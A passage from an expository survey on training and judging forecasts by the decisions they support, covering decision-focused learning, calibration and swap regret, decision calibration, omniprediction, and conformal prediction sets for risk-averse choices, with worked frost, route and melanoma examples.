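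Donti and colleagues tested decision-focused training on a scheduling problem with more than eight years of electricity data. An operator has to decide how much power to generate in each of the next 24 hours, and a unit of shortage costs 100 times as much as a unit of excess. A network trained on squared error gave the most accurate demand forecasts, but training on the cost of the schedule lowered that cost by 38.6% on later data. The decision-trained network also beat a third network, trained on squared errors reweighted by cost, by 8.6%. All the models assumed normally distributed errors, which they knew to be false. Some of the gain may therefore come from compensating for a poor description of the uncertainty, and a better description might have achieved part of it without decision-focused training.

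In a further test on battery storage, the decision-trained network had a lower average loss at each of four settings, though the differences were not statistically significant. That test treated each day as a separate problem. Peršak and Anjos (2024), in *Decision-Focused Forecasting*, point out that charging a battery now limits what its operator can do later. They pass the gradient from one decision to the next, so that training accounts for a forecast's effect on later decisions as well as the immediate one. They report better results on a similar battery task.

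Linear problems need an extra step because the best plan jumps from corner to corner as the predicted costs change. Wilder and colleagues smooth these jumps by adding a small penalty, γ times the squared length of the plan. In the driver's case, let x be the share of trips on the back road. With γ = 0.25, the penalty is 0.25(x² + (1 − x)²), and the best share for a predicted cost p between 0.5 and 1.5 is 1.5 − p. Lowering the prediction from 1.1 to 1.09 raises the back road's share from 40% to 41% and slightly reduces the true cost, so the gradient now points in the right direction.

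The gradient vanishes again if the model predicts more than 1.5, because the share then stays at zero. A larger γ would widen the useful range, but the plans used in training would differ more from those the driver will follow. After training, Wilder and colleagues remove the penalty and solve the original problem.

### Perturbation and learned losses

Adding random noise to the predictions also smooths the loss. If the model predicts 1.1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2, the noisy prediction falls below 1 about 31% of the time, and the average decision loss is about 0.069. With a prediction of 1.05, the figures are about 40% and 0.060. The average loss changes smoothly even though each decision jumps, so the modeller can estimate a gradient from repeated draws of the noise.

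*PolyStepOR* (Nguyen, Gust and Le, 2026) perturbs the model's parameters instead. It moves them a fixed distance in each of several directions, solves the decision problems for each altered model, and compares the costs of the resulting plans on the same training cases. It then takes a step that favours the directions whose plans had lower costs. This procedure requires no derivatives, but the moves must be long enough to reach another cone. Otherwise, all the altered models produce the same plans and the comparison is uninformative.

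Another approach is to learn the shape of the loss before training the model. Liu describes a method by Shah and colleagues that uses the optimiser to find the decision loss of many possible predictions for each training case, then fits a simple convex function to the results. The modeller can then train on these functions as easily as on squared error. The sampled predictions and the chosen shape limit how accurately the functions approximate the decision loss. Shah and colleagues later trained a second model to predict each function's parameters from the case's features, so that data from one case can improve the functions for similar cases.

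### The cost of training

An obvious objection to training the forecast on the decision is the computing time it takes. *A Dual Perspective on Decision-Focused Learning* (Rodriguez-Diaz, Bansak and Paulson, 2025) compares the time each method takes per training case in each pass through the data. In the table, M is the time to update the predictive model, O the time to solve the decision problem and D the time to differentiate through the optimiser.

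| Method | Time per case in each pass |
|---|---|
| Two-stage | M |
| SPO+ | M + O |
| Differentiating through the optimiser | M + O + D |
| Learned local losses | M, after many solves per case beforehand |
| Dual-guided loss, solving every U passes | M + O/U |

The last row is the method Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues propose. When refugees are assigned to towns with limited places, solving the full assignment problem once gives a dual variable for each town, which measures how much the overall result would improve if the town had one more place. With the right values for these variables, a planner can consider each person separately and choose the town with the highest predicted outcome after subtracting the town's dual variable. Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues train the model on a smoothed version of these separate choices and only occasionally solve the full problem again to update the dual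 variables.

Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues tested their method on matching 10 or 50 people to three locations, and on choosing the most valuable time slots within a budget. It reached a low decision loss much faster than SPO+ or differentiation through the optimiser. On the larger problems, differentiation eventually did slightly better, but took about 100 times as long. The method applies only when the decision is to choose one option from each of several groups, as in matching, routing and selecting items. They say this covers five of the seven tasks in a widely used benchmark. They did not test the learned local losses or versions of SPO+ that reuse stored solutions, so the comparison doesn't establish that their method is the fastest available.

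Researchers have kept looking for ways to avoid repeatedly solving the optimization problem. *Scalable Decision Focused Learning via Online Trainable Surrogates* (2025) replaces the decision loss with a substitute that is also learned during training, and *A Solver-Free Training Method for Predict-then-Optimize* (2026) aims to train without the solver.

Sometimes finding the best plans even for past cases takes too long. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of dividing a city into delivery districts, where finding the best plan for 60 areas and ten districts can take about 400 days on a single processor core. Their method needs only the cost of each plan it tries. On 35 districting problems, its average cost was 554.0, about as good as the 557.7 achieved by a specialised method that had learned from optimal plans for small cities. It still has to solve many decision problems during training,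 so it is most useful when trying out a plan takes much less computing than finding the best one.

### Less accurate models that made better decisions

The early experiments by Wilder and colleagues still clearly illustrate that greater accuracy does not always lead to better decisions. They trained the same network architectures in two ways, for accuracy and for decision quality, to show the effect of the training. They also trained a random forest of 100 decision trees for accuracy. They averaged the results over 30 random divisions of the data, with 80% of the problems for training and 20% for testing.

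In an advertising task, the planner picks from 100 channels to reach as many of 500 customers as possible, without knowing the probability that each channel will reach each customer. The links between channels and customers came from records of advertisers' bids at Yahoo, but Wilder and colleagues generated the probabilities and features artificially. In a film task, the planner picks from 100 films to include as many of 500 well-known actors as possible, and the model must predict which actors appear in which films from users' ratings alone. The table shows the results when the planner could pick ten channels or ten films. Cross-entropy is the average logarithmic penalty for the predicted probabilities. Lower values are better for both error measures.

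| Model and training | Customers reached | Squared error × 1,000 | Actors included | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer network, decision | 72.6 | 8.67 | 29.8 | 1.053 |
| Two-layer network, decision | 67.6 | 17.12 | 26.3 | 1.004 |
| One-layer network, accuracy | 45.6 | 0.50 | 8.4 | 0.703 |
| Two-layer network, accuracy | 18.9 | 0.53 | 22.8 | 0.690 |
| Random forest, accuracy | 72.4 | 0.35 | 15.7 | 0.689 |
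| Random choice | 18.9 | – | 16.2 | – |

In the advertising task, the one-layer network with decision-focused training had 17 times the squared error of the same network trained for accuracy, but it reached 59% more customers. In the film task, it had the worst cross-entropy of all the models but included the most actors.

A third task was to match scientific papers that cite each other, using only the words they contain. The two-layer network made 6.15 correct matches on average after decision-focused training, compared with 3.49 after training for accuracy and 3.66 for the random forest. The one-layer networks did about as badly as random choice with either kind of training, so decision-focused training could not make up for a model that was too simple.

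In the advertising problem, the probabilities of reaching each customer add up to less than 1 for most channels, but Wilder and colleagues found that the one-layer network predicted totals of at least 13 for all of them. It still put the channels in nearly the right order, and its predicted totals correlated closely with the true ones (r² = 0.94). A planner who can pick only ten channels needs to know which are best, so it doesn't matter if the predictions are too high for all of them.

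Two results from the advertising task in the table call for some caution. The random forest was the most accurate model and did as well as the best network, so accuracy and good decisions can go together when the features are informative. The accuracy-trained two-layer network did no better than random choice, which makes it a weak baseline. The film and matching tasks, whose features were less informative, give stronger support for decision-focused training.

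### More recent results

Later studies have found smaller gains on more realistic problems. In *Decision-focused learning for optimal PV-Battery scheduling*, Depoortere, Kazmi and Driesen (2026) used solar output and electricity consumption from 20 houses in Utrecht to simulate how each household would run a battery. A network trained to predict solar output accurately had an error of 8.2%. Training it on the household's electricity bill raised the error to 19.9% but lowered costs by 3.6%, on a scale that runs from no optimisation to a perfect forecast. Training for accuracy first and then for cost worked best, lowering costs by about 8% with an error of 13.7%. The batteries and prices were artificial, and the weather forecasts were made by adding noise to real weather data.

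Depoortere and colleagues also list the gains from seven earlier studies of energy decisions. Four report savings or extra profits of about 5% to 10%, and the other three report about 1% or less. Since researchers are more likely to publish successes, a company considering the method should probably expect gains at the lower end of these results. Most of the evidence comes from recorded or simulated data, although researchers have run a field trial in a maternal health programme.

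No training method is best on every problem. *Decision-Focused Learning: Foundations, State of the Art, Benchmark and Future Opportunities* (Mandi, Kotary and colleagues, 2024) compiled seven standard tasks for comparing such methods. Nguyen and colleagues tested their method on five of them. In portfolio selection, its average decision loss was about 40% lower than that of SPO+. In two tasks based on energy prices, it was statistically indistinguishable from the best existing method. It did less well at finding shortest paths, particularly when the true costs were furthest from the linear model it was training.

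### Training for one objective

Decision-focused training can produce a model that works well for one decision and badly for another, just as the grower's forecaster in the previous section served one user well and doubled another's costs. Suppose a ferry opens at a cost of 0.5, less than either the motorway or the back road. The model that predicts 1.1 for the back road now sends the driver to the ferry, the best choice. The model that predicts 0.1 had a perfect score before the ferry opened, but it now sends the driver down the back road at a cost of 0.9, for a decision loss of 0.4.

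One argument for training a forecast on a particular decision is that many organisations make the same decision every day. A grid operator that schedules generation under stable penalties has little reason to care whether its demand forecast would suit anyone else. If the penalties change, it can retrain the model, and the argument is stronger when retraining takes less computation. The argument doesn't apply to a public forecaster who cannot know the users' objectives.

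Modellers can also compromise by training on a mixture of decision loss and prediction error. Donti and colleagues say that one would typically want such a mixture in practice, and Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues add squared error to their loss to stabilise training. For yes-or-no events, adding the Brier score gives some weight to users with other cost-loss ratios, and a larger Brier term gives them more.

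### Predictions that are no longer estimates

A related complaint is that the predictions lose their ordinary meaning. In a linear problem, multiplying all the predictions by 1,000 leaves every decision unchanged, so the decision loss does not tie them to the scale of real costs. In a two-route example like Liu's, the lines that Elmachtoub and Grigas fit with the decision loss lead to the right route every time but do not resemble the data. Anyone who read them as travel times would be badly misled, and an auditor could not check them against observed travel times in the usual way.

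Advocates can answer that these numbers are internal settings for the optimiser, and that an auditor should check the costs of the resulting plans instead. This is reasonable if only the optimiser uses the numbers, but less so if staff also use them to spot faults, or override the plan when a prediction looks wrong.

Keeping predictions close to the truth may also make a model more robust. In *On the Robustness of Decision-Focused Learning*, Farhat (2023) took models trained by ten decision-focused methods and made small changes to their inputs, chosen to do the most harm. Farhat proposes that the models that best withstand such changes are those that reach good decisions without straying from the true values. If so, mixing in prediction error or training for accuracy first may improve robustness as well as make a model easier to interpret. The results of Depoortere and colleagues suggest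 that this need not make decisions worse, since their two-step training lowered cost and improved accuracy compared with training on cost alone.

### Uncertain constraints

So far, the model has predicted costs, and the set of feasible plans has been known. If the model has to predict a constraint, such as the capacity of a lorry, the optimiser may produce a plan that can't be carried out. Such a plan has no defined cost, so the decision loss is undefined. Mandi and colleagues therefore leave these problems out of their survey, and note that the learning problem is well defined only if there is some way to correct an infeasible plan.

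The usual solution is to specify how the plan will be corrected. For example, if the lorry is too small, the driver leaves some parcels behind and the company pays a penalty for each. The loss can then be the cost of the corrected plan plus the penalty. Nguyen and colleagues tested this on the problem of packing items into a knapsack whose capacity the model had to predict. At the highest penalty, the average loss relative to the optimum was 2.52 for a model trained on squared error and 0.48 for one trained with their method. When the model had to predict the items' weights instead, their method lowered the loss from 0.61 to 0.29. An existing method lowered it to 0.22 by drawing predictions at random and shifting their distribution towards those that lead to plans with a low loss.

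A model can have a low average loss even if most of its plans are infeasible. Nguyen and colleagues also considered a brass factory that buys ore from ten suppliers without knowing exactly how much copper and zinc the ore contains. With their method, 55.5% of the purchases fell short of the factory's requirements before correction, compared with 53.2% for a model trained on squared error. Another method they compared adds a separate penalty for infeasible plans during training. Increasing the penalty's weight reduces shortfalls but makes the feasible purchases more expensive, so the factory has to decide how much to pay to avoid running short.

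## The case for one forecast with guarantees for many decision makers

The third position is meant for a public forecaster who doesn't know the true probabilities or the users' costs. The forecaster names a class of users and promises that none of them will regret acting as if the forecast were true. The forecaster can keep this promise without learning anyone's costs, and sometimes with forecasts that are far from the true probabilities.

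### Why users can take a calibrated forecast at face value

The simplest such promise is calibration. Simeone's result that the best response is the optimal way to use a calibrated forecast has a short proof. Take all the nights on which the forecaster gives frost a probability of p. If the forecasts are calibrated, frost comes on a fraction p of those nights. Write ℓ(a, 1) for the loss from action a when there is frost and ℓ(a, 0) for the loss when there is none. A user who takes action a on all those nights has an average loss of

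p ℓ(a, 1) + (1 − p) ℓ(a, 0).

This is also the expected loss the user would calculate from the forecast. The best response minimizes it, so no other action does better on those nights. Because this holds for every value of p, no other way of turning forecasts into actions does better overall.

Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making*, call the match between expected and actual losses "no surprises", and the optimality of the best response "no regrets". Conversely, a forecast must be calibrated to guarantee every user no regrets. If frost comes on a fraction q of the nights with forecast p, and q differs from p, a user whose cost-loss ratio lies between p and q takes the action with the higher average loss over those nights.

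Swap regret is smaller than the decision loss, which compares the user with someone who knew the outcome. It is the most a user could have saved by changing their actions according to a fixed rule, such as leaving the crop uncovered every time they had covered it. A grower who covers the crop whenever a calibrated forecast is 0.3 will often do so unnecessarily, but has no swap regret if covering costs less on average than not covering. Forecasts are calibrated exactly when every user who best responds to them has zero swap regret.

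### What miscalibration costs

The usual measure of miscalibration is expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between the forecast and the observed frequency. Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, give an example where it is misleading. A forecaster predicts a 40% chance of rain on half the days, and it rains on 20% of them. On the other half, the forecast is 60% and it rains on 80% of them. The ECE is 0.2, but someone who takes an umbrella when rain is more likely than not loses nothing by trusting the forecasts, because correcting them to 20% and 80% would not change any choice.

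Other users do lose. Suppose someone can pay 0.3 to avoid a loss of 1. They buy protection when the forecast is 0.4, although going without would cost only 0.2 on average. They waste 0.1 on half the days, an average of 0.05 a day.

Hu and Wu define the calibration decision loss (CDL) as the largest average gain that any user with payoffs between 0 and 1 could get from having the forecasts recalibrated. It is at least as large as any such user's swap regret. They show that

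ECE² ≤ CDL ≤ 2 ECE.

The two measures differ most when small errors are spread over many forecast values. Suppose forecasts are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each is 0.01 too high. The ECE is then 0.01. A user with a given cost-loss ratio acts wrongly only when the forecast is less than 0.01 above that ratio. This happens on about one day in a hundred, and the average loss on those days is 0.005 of the amount at stake. Averaged over all days, the loss is 0.00005 of that amount.

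A weaker measure, U-calibration, compares the user only with someone who acts on the same fixed forecast every day. Suppose a forecaster gives a 0.25 chance of rain on half the days, all of which stay dry, and a 0.75 chance on the rest, all of which are rainy. No user would do better with a fixed forecast, so the U-calibration error is zero. Yet a user with a cost-loss ratio of 0.8 never buys protection, and so loses 1 on every rainy day, although protection would have cost only 0.8.

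Theorists compare these measures by how fast a forecaster can reduce them when the outcomes are picked by an adversary who knows the forecaster's method and past record. The adversary can defeat any deterministic method by making it rain whenever the forecast is 0.5 or less and keeping it dry otherwise. Foster and Vohra showed in 1998 that a forecaster who draws each forecast at random can avoid this and reduce ECE at a rate of T^(−1/3) over T days. Qiao and Valiant proved in 2021 that no method can reduce ECE faster than T^(−0.472). Hu and Wu's algorithm reduces CDL at a rate of log T/√T, close to the best possible rate of 1/√T.

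This proves that protecting decision makers is easier than achieving a low ECE, but the difference appears only in very long sequences. If all the constants in these rates were 1, log T/√T would fall below T^(−1/3) after about 25 million days, and below T^(−0.472) only after about 10^81 days.

### Checking the promise from data

Suppose an auditor has a finite record from a perfectly calibrated forecaster that never issues exactly the same forecast twice. With hindsight, the auditor could replace each forecast with what happened that day, so some users would seem to have large regrets however long the record is. Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* to prove that no measure can both limit the swap regret of every user who best responds exactly and shrink to zero on growing samples from any calibrated forecaster.

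One remedy is to count only corrections that never lower the forecast as the original rises. Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues show that an auditor can then use a finite sample to estimate the loss. Fitting such a curve, as Dimitriadis and colleagues do for reliability diagrams, gives a forecast that is nearly as good as any such correction under every bounded proper score. The restriction excludes any gain from reversing the order of two forecasts.

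Another remedy is to change how people use the forecast. Suppose it rains on half the days, and a forecaster says 0.49 on those days and 0.51 on the dry ones. A user who prepares for rain only when the forecast is above 0.5 is wrong every day. If the user rounds forecasts to the nearest tenth, both become 0.5, which is calibrated because it rains half the time. Bairaktari and colleagues propose a measure for users who apply a softened form of rounding. The measure bounds these users' swap regret against every possible swap, and an auditor can estimate it at close to the best possible rate.

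The same example shows the weakness of smooth calibration, a popular measure that is easy to estimate because it ignores abrupt differences between neighbouring forecasts. The smooth calibration error of these forecasts is only about 0.005. *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2026) shows that adding random noise to the forecasts restores a guarantee. The noise should be about as large as the square root of the smooth calibration error, here 0.07. The remaining regret, measured against corrections of forecasts that are also noisy, is of the same order. With this noise the user is right on about 43% of days, still below the 50% that a constant forecast of 0.5 would give.

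### Many outcomes and decision calibration

Full calibration becomes much harder when there are more than two outcomes. A forecast is then a list of probabilities, and an auditor has to check the outcome frequencies for every list the forecaster uses. If the forecaster rounds each probability to a tenth, there are 66 possible lists for three outcomes and 8,008 for seven. The number of lists can grow exponentially with the number of outcomes, and so can the data required.

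Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, observe that most users choose among only a few actions, so many differences between lists don't matter to them. Their condition, decision calibration, requires the forecasts to be right on average over all the cases in which a user takes the same action. If p̂(X) is the forecast for a case with features X, Y is the outcome, and δ is a rule that turns forecasts into actions, then for every action a

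E[(Y − p̂(X)) · 1{δ(p̂(X)) = a}] = 0.

The factor 1{…} is 1 when the rule chooses a and 0 otherwise. The equation must hold for every rule that is a best response for some user in the stated class.

Here is a forecast of three outcomes that is miscalibrated but harmless to a particular grower.

| Nights | Forecast of no, light and hard frost | Observed frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 |
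| 40 | 0.9, 0.1, 0 | 0.8, 0.2, 0 |
| 20 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 |

Covering the crop costs the grower 20 a night. An uncovered crop loses 20 in a light frost and 100 in a hard one. From the forecasts, the grower expects to lose 14, 2 and 56 per uncovered night in the three groups, so the grower covers the crop only on the last 20 nights. Actual losses in the first two groups average 12 and 4. Over those 80 nights together, the expected and actual losses both average 8 a night, and the grower has no reason to act differently. Merging the two groups into a single forecast of 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05 would give full calibration without changing what the grower does. Zhao and colleagues prove that such a merger is always possible for a user with a fixed number of actions if the forecasts are decision calibrated for all such users.

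The forecasts in the table do not meet that wider standard. For example, suppose a road crew can pay 25 a night to grit the roads and avoid a loss of 100 from any frost. It grits on the first 40 nights, when the forecast chance of frost is 0.3, but frost comes on only 20% of them, so it would have saved an average of 5 a night by not gritting. On the next 40 nights it does not grit, expecting to lose an average of 10 a night, but it loses 20.

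To repair such errors, Zhao and colleagues search for the user whose choices of action divide the cases into groups with the largest average errors. They correct the forecasts in each group by its average error, then search again. In the table, the first correction could lower the forecast of light frost on the first 40 nights from 0.2 to 0.1. The amount of data needed grows only polynomially with the numbers of actions and outcomes, and the corrections do not raise the squared error, apart from a small allowance for sampling error.

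The method was tested on images of skin lesions with seven possible diagnoses. A hospital that used the original network's probabilities to decide whom to treat would generally have had much larger losses than it expected. After the correction, the expected and actual losses nearly matched. Across 500 randomly generated loss functions with three actions each, the decisions improved only slightly. The method also helped on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 categories, but by less. The main benefit was therefore more accurate estimates of the losses from decisions, though most of the loss functions were artificial.

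### Losses that depend on more than the mean

A calibrated forecast of mean demand isn't enough for the shop that needs the 0.8 quantile, or for a risk-averse investor. The forecaster can add features of the outcome, such as the probability that demand exceeds each of several levels, until a weighted sum of the features closely approximates every user's loss.

The number of features can become very large. The method in *Omnipredictors for Regression and the Approximate Rank of Convex Functions* (2024) has a running time that grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. Lu, Roth and Shi (2025), in *Sample Efficient Omniprediction and Downstream Swap Regret for Non-Linear Losses*, reduced the amount of data needed to a polynomial in the inverse of the error, for all losses that change at a limited rate with the outcome. Their general bound still grows exponentially with the number of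 quantities to forecast, but they prove better bounds for some standard economic utility functions.

Tang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Dimension-Free Decision Calibration for Nonlinear Loss Functions*, found that the number of cases needed also depends on how users respond to the forecast. If users always choose the action with the lowest predicted loss, even checking decision calibration takes a number of cases that grows at least as fast as √m, where m is the number of features. The dependence on m disappears if users respond smoothly, choosing each action with a probability that falls gradually as its predicted loss rises. For example, a grower who expects to lose 10 with covers and 12 without might use them 88% of the time. Such a user accepts a slightly higher predicted loss on average in exchange for a guarantee that the forecaster can provide without needing more cases as the number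 of features grows.

### Omniprediction

Calibration and decision calibration compare users only with others who see the same forecasts and nothing else. Suppose half of all nights are clear, with frost on 50% of them, and half are cloudy, with frost on 10%. A forecast of 0.3 every night is calibrated. Covering a crop for a night costs 20, and frost on an uncovered crop costs 100. A grower who relies on the forecast expects to lose 30 a night without covers, so she uses them every night and pays 20. A neighbour with the same costs who ignores the forecast and covers only on clear nights pays 20 on those nights and loses an average of 10 on cloudy ones, which averages 15 a night.

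Omniprediction rules this out. Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues (2021), in *Omnipredictors*, define an omnipredictor by a family of losses and a benchmark class of rules that choose actions from the available features. A forecast f is an omnipredictor if, for every loss ℓ in the family and every rule c in the class,

E[ℓ(k(f(x)), y)] ≤ E[ℓ(c(x), y)] + ε,

where k(f(x)) is, in essence, the best response to the forecast under ℓ, and ε is a small permitted error. The best rule may differ from one user to another, but the forecast is the same for all of them.

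The true probabilities satisfy this condition for any losses and any benchmark class, but usually nobody can learn them. An omnipredictor only has to match the best rules in the class. If the class includes every rule that decision-focused training could produce from a given family of models, each user does nearly as well with the omnipredictor as with a model trained on their own loss, even when the models are misspecified. The omnipredictor usually has to lie outside that family. In one example from Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues, the direction of the best straight line for separating two groups changes with how harmful a miss is relative to a false alarm, so no single line is best for every user.

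Omnipredictors can be obtained through multicalibration, a condition from research on fairness. Among cases with the same forecast, multicalibration requires almost no covariance between the outcome and any benchmark rule, so the rule's variation within that group hardly helps to predict the outcome. If the loss is convex and changes at a limited rate with the action, the rule can do little better within the group than a constant action, and the best constant action is the best response to the forecast.

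Gopalan, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability*, found a simpler argument. Imagine a world in which outcomes follow the forecasts exactly. The forecasts are true there, so the best response does at least as well as any benchmark rule. Now suppose that moving between the real and imaginary worlds changes the average loss by at most ε, both for the best response and for each benchmark rule. Then

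real loss of the best response
≤ imaginary loss of the best response + ε
≤ imaginary loss of the rule + ε
≤ real loss of the rule + 2ε.

Calibration ensures that the best response has nearly the same loss in both worlds. For the benchmark rules, the forecaster needs multiaccuracy, meaning that forecast errors are uncorrelated with certain functions of the rules. For the rule "cover on clear nights", the forecasts must be right on average on clear nights. The constant forecast of 0.3 fails this test, while forecasts of 0.5 on clear nights and 0.1 on cloudy ones pass it and lower the grower's cost to 15. A forecaster can satisfy both conditions by alternating between removing correlations and recalibrating. Each step lowers the squared error, so the process must end.

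Early methods needed a lot of data. The amount required by Gopalan, Hu and colleagues' method grows as 1/ε^10, where ε is the permitted error, so halving the error multiplies it by 1,024. In *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction*, Okoroafor, Kleinberg and Kim (2025) showed that a forecaster can serve a very broad family of losses with about as much data as it takes to minimise one of them. Halving the error then multiplies the requirement by only four. They replaced full calibration with the weaker condition that forecasts be right on average on either side of any threshold. *An Efficient Black-Box Reduction from Online Learning to Multicalibration* (2026) gives efficient methods for more than two outcomes.

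Liu, Luo and Ratliff (2026), in *Omniprediction for All Mixable Proper Losses and Beyond*, have since found where the guarantee fails when an adversary chooses the sequence of cases. The table shows how a user's total excess loss over T rounds, relative to the best of a finite set of benchmarks, depends on the losses the forecaster must serve. Mixable proper losses include the Brier and logarithmic scores.

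| Losses to serve | Total excess loss |
|---|---|
| A fixed list of mixable proper losses | Does not grow with T |
| All mixable proper losses | About T^(1/3) |
| A fixed list of bounded losses | About √T |
| All bounded proper losses | At least T/12 in the worst case |

The last row means that no forecaster can protect every user at once, even against two simple benchmarks. The loss of a user with a given cost-loss ratio jumps when the forecast crosses that ratio. An adversary can arrange the cases so that, once the outcomes are known, there is some ratio at which one of the benchmarks was right every time. A forecaster can avoid the problem by promising less, for example by serving only users whose ratios are on a fixed list, such as the whole percentages. The problem also arises only in the adversarial setting, and for cases drawn from a stable distribution, the method of Okoroafor and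 colleagues still covers all bounded proper losses.

### Limits of the guarantees

The permitted error is the same for every user, even though their stakes differ. A user with a cost-loss ratio of 0.01, who is probably guarding against a rare disaster, can always buy protection for 0.01 of the possible loss. A guarantee of coming within 0.01 of the best benchmark is therefore worthless to that user.

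An omnipredictor may also leave users with no regret about their decisions but with losses they didn't expect. *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction* (2026) proves that an omnipredictor's average forecast need not even match the overall frequency of the event. Users who want to budget for their losses should therefore ask for calibration as well.

All these guarantees hold on average. Zhao and colleagues warn that a hospital can rely on such a guarantee for its patients as a group but cannot offer it to an individual patient. Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues show how to extend the guarantee to each of many overlapping groups, if the forecaster lists the groups in advance and has data on them. A grower who knows that cold air collects in one field has information the forecaster lacks, and may do better by departing from the best response to the forecast.

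These guarantees, like the case for accurate probabilities, assume that the action doesn't affect the outcome. *2-Step Agent* (2026) describes two situations that look identical in the forecaster's data. In one, past doses of a treatment averaged one unit above a reference level, and each additional unit raised the outcome by 1. In the other, they averaged one unit below it, and each additional unit lowered the outcome by 1. The same forecast is perfectly calibrated in both, but increasing the dose helps patients in the first and harms them in the second.

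Finally, forecasters may have aims of their own. Tang, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Persuasive Prediction via Decision Calibration*, give the example of a power company that forecasts strain on the grid to encourage customers to save electricity. Their algorithm finds a forecast that nearly maximises the forecaster's own utility among those that are decision-calibrated. Users still have almost no swap regret, but they may learn less than the forecaster could have told them. For example, a company that hires out frost covers would like to announce a risk of 0.3 every night, even if it knew that the risk was 0.5 on clear nights and 0.1 on cloudy ones. The grower would then hire covers every night for 20 instead of paying an average of 15. An audit of calibration would find no fault unless it included the neighbour's rule as a benchmark.

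## The case for prediction sets when bad outcomes must be rare

Guarantees about average losses do not satisfy every user. A doctor may accept a lower average benefit to make disastrous choices rare. Advocates of prediction sets argue that such a user does not need probability forecasts. The forecaster supplies a set of outcomes that contains the true one with, say, 95% probability, and the user picks the action with the best worst case in that set.

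### How to build a set from any model

Conformal prediction is a family of methods for turning a model's output into prediction sets with a chosen coverage. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, describe a common form, split conformal prediction. Suppose a network gives probabilities for skin conditions from a photograph, and the forecaster will tolerate a share α of sets that miss the true condition. The forecaster takes four steps:

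1. Choose a score for how badly an outcome fits a case. A simple one is 1 minus the model's probability for that outcome.
2. Take n cases with known outcomes that the model did not see in training, and compute the score of the true outcome in each.
3. Sort these scores from lowest to highest. The threshold is the score at position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up.
4. For a new case, include every outcome whose score is no higher than the threshold.

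With 99 held-out photographs and α = 0.05, the threshold is the 95th smallest score. If that score is 0.9, the set for a new patient contains every condition the model gives a probability of at least 0.1.

The argument for coverage requires only that the new case and the held-out cases are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The score of the new patient's true condition is then equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks. It has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 95, in which case the set contains the true condition. This holds even if the model is poor, though the sets will then usually be large. But the argument fails if the new patients differ from the held-out ones, for example because the clinic has started to serve an older population.

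The 95% is an average over patients and over possible held-out samples. Suppose 90% of patients have common conditions and their sets contain the truth 99% of the time, while everyone else's do so only 59% of the time. Average coverage is still 95%. Hullman and colleagues point out that some applied papers wrongly describe such sets as personalised measures of uncertainty. Without assumptions about how the data arise, no useful method can guarantee coverage for each case. A forecaster can get close to this guarantee for groups listed in advance, but this takes more data.

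### Choosing by the worst case

*Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues, 2025) connects prediction sets to value at risk, a measure from finance. The value at risk of an action is the highest ν such that the user obtains a utility of at least ν with probability at least 1 − α. The paper's risk-averse user wants the action with the highest value at risk.

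Consider a doctor who must decide whether to treat a skin lesion or wait. The table gives the utilities.

| Action | Benign | Melanoma |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 100 | 0 |
| Treat | 60 | 80 |

Suppose the probability of melanoma is 0.06 and α is 0.05. A set containing only "benign" would be right 94% of the time, short of the required 95%, so the set must contain both outcomes. The worst case is 0 for waiting and 60 for treating, so the doctor treats. This follows the max-min rule, which chooses the action with the highest minimum utility over the outcomes in the set. A doctor who maximises expected utility would wait, because waiting is worth 94 on average and treating 61.2. That doctor would treat only if the probability of melanoma were above one third.

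Treating also has the higher value at risk here. Simeone gives a short proof that the two rules agree when the set is well designed. If the best action yields at least ν with probability 1 − α, then the set of all outcomes for which it yields at least ν has the required coverage, and the action's worst case in that set is at least ν. Conversely, given any set with the required coverage, every action yields at least its worst case in the set whenever the set contains the true outcome, which happens with probability at least 1 − α. An action's worst case in the set therefore can't exceed its value at risk.

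Kiyani and colleagues extend the argument to coverage that holds only on average over cases. Their user states a guaranteed utility for each case and wants the average of these guarantees to be as high as possible, while the actual utility falls short in at most a share α of cases. They prove three results:

- If the user knows only the sets and their coverage, and α is below 0.5, the max-min rule gives the best guarantee against the worst distribution consistent with that coverage.
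- A user who knows the full distribution can do no better than one who receives only the best-designed sets and follows the max-min rule.
- A single number, in effect a price for coverage, determines the best-designed sets.

In the lesion example, adding melanoma to the set raises coverage by the probability of melanoma, p, and lowers the guaranteed utility from 100 to 60. With a weight of 800 per unit of coverage, adding melanoma is worthwhile if 800p exceeds 40, which means p exceeds 0.05. The designer chooses the weight so that the overall share of misses is α.

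When a 5% limit on misses applies to the average over all patients, one patient's treatment can depend on the other patients' risks. Suppose half of a clinic's patients have a melanoma risk of 0.01 and half have a risk of 0.06. Only 3.5% of all patients have melanoma, so every patient's prediction set can contain "benign" alone, and the doctor treats no one, including the patients at 0.06. If every patient had a risk of 0.06, the doctor would have to treat about one in six of them to keep untreated melanomas to 5% of patients, even though all of them have the same risk.

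The best-designed sets are also easy to misread as lists of the diagnoses worth considering. Suppose a lesion is benign with probability 0.91, melanoma with probability 0.05 and a harmless rash with probability 0.04, and that waiting is worth 90 for a rash and treating 60. A set of the two likeliest outcomes contains melanoma, so the doctor treats, with a guarantee of 60. A set of "benign" and "rash" has 95% coverage and lets the doctor wait with a guarantee of 90, so it is better by the standard of Kiyani and colleagues. In general, the best-designed sets leave out the outcomes that would be worst for the recommended action, because their purpose is to justify that action at a stated risk.

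### The algorithm and its results

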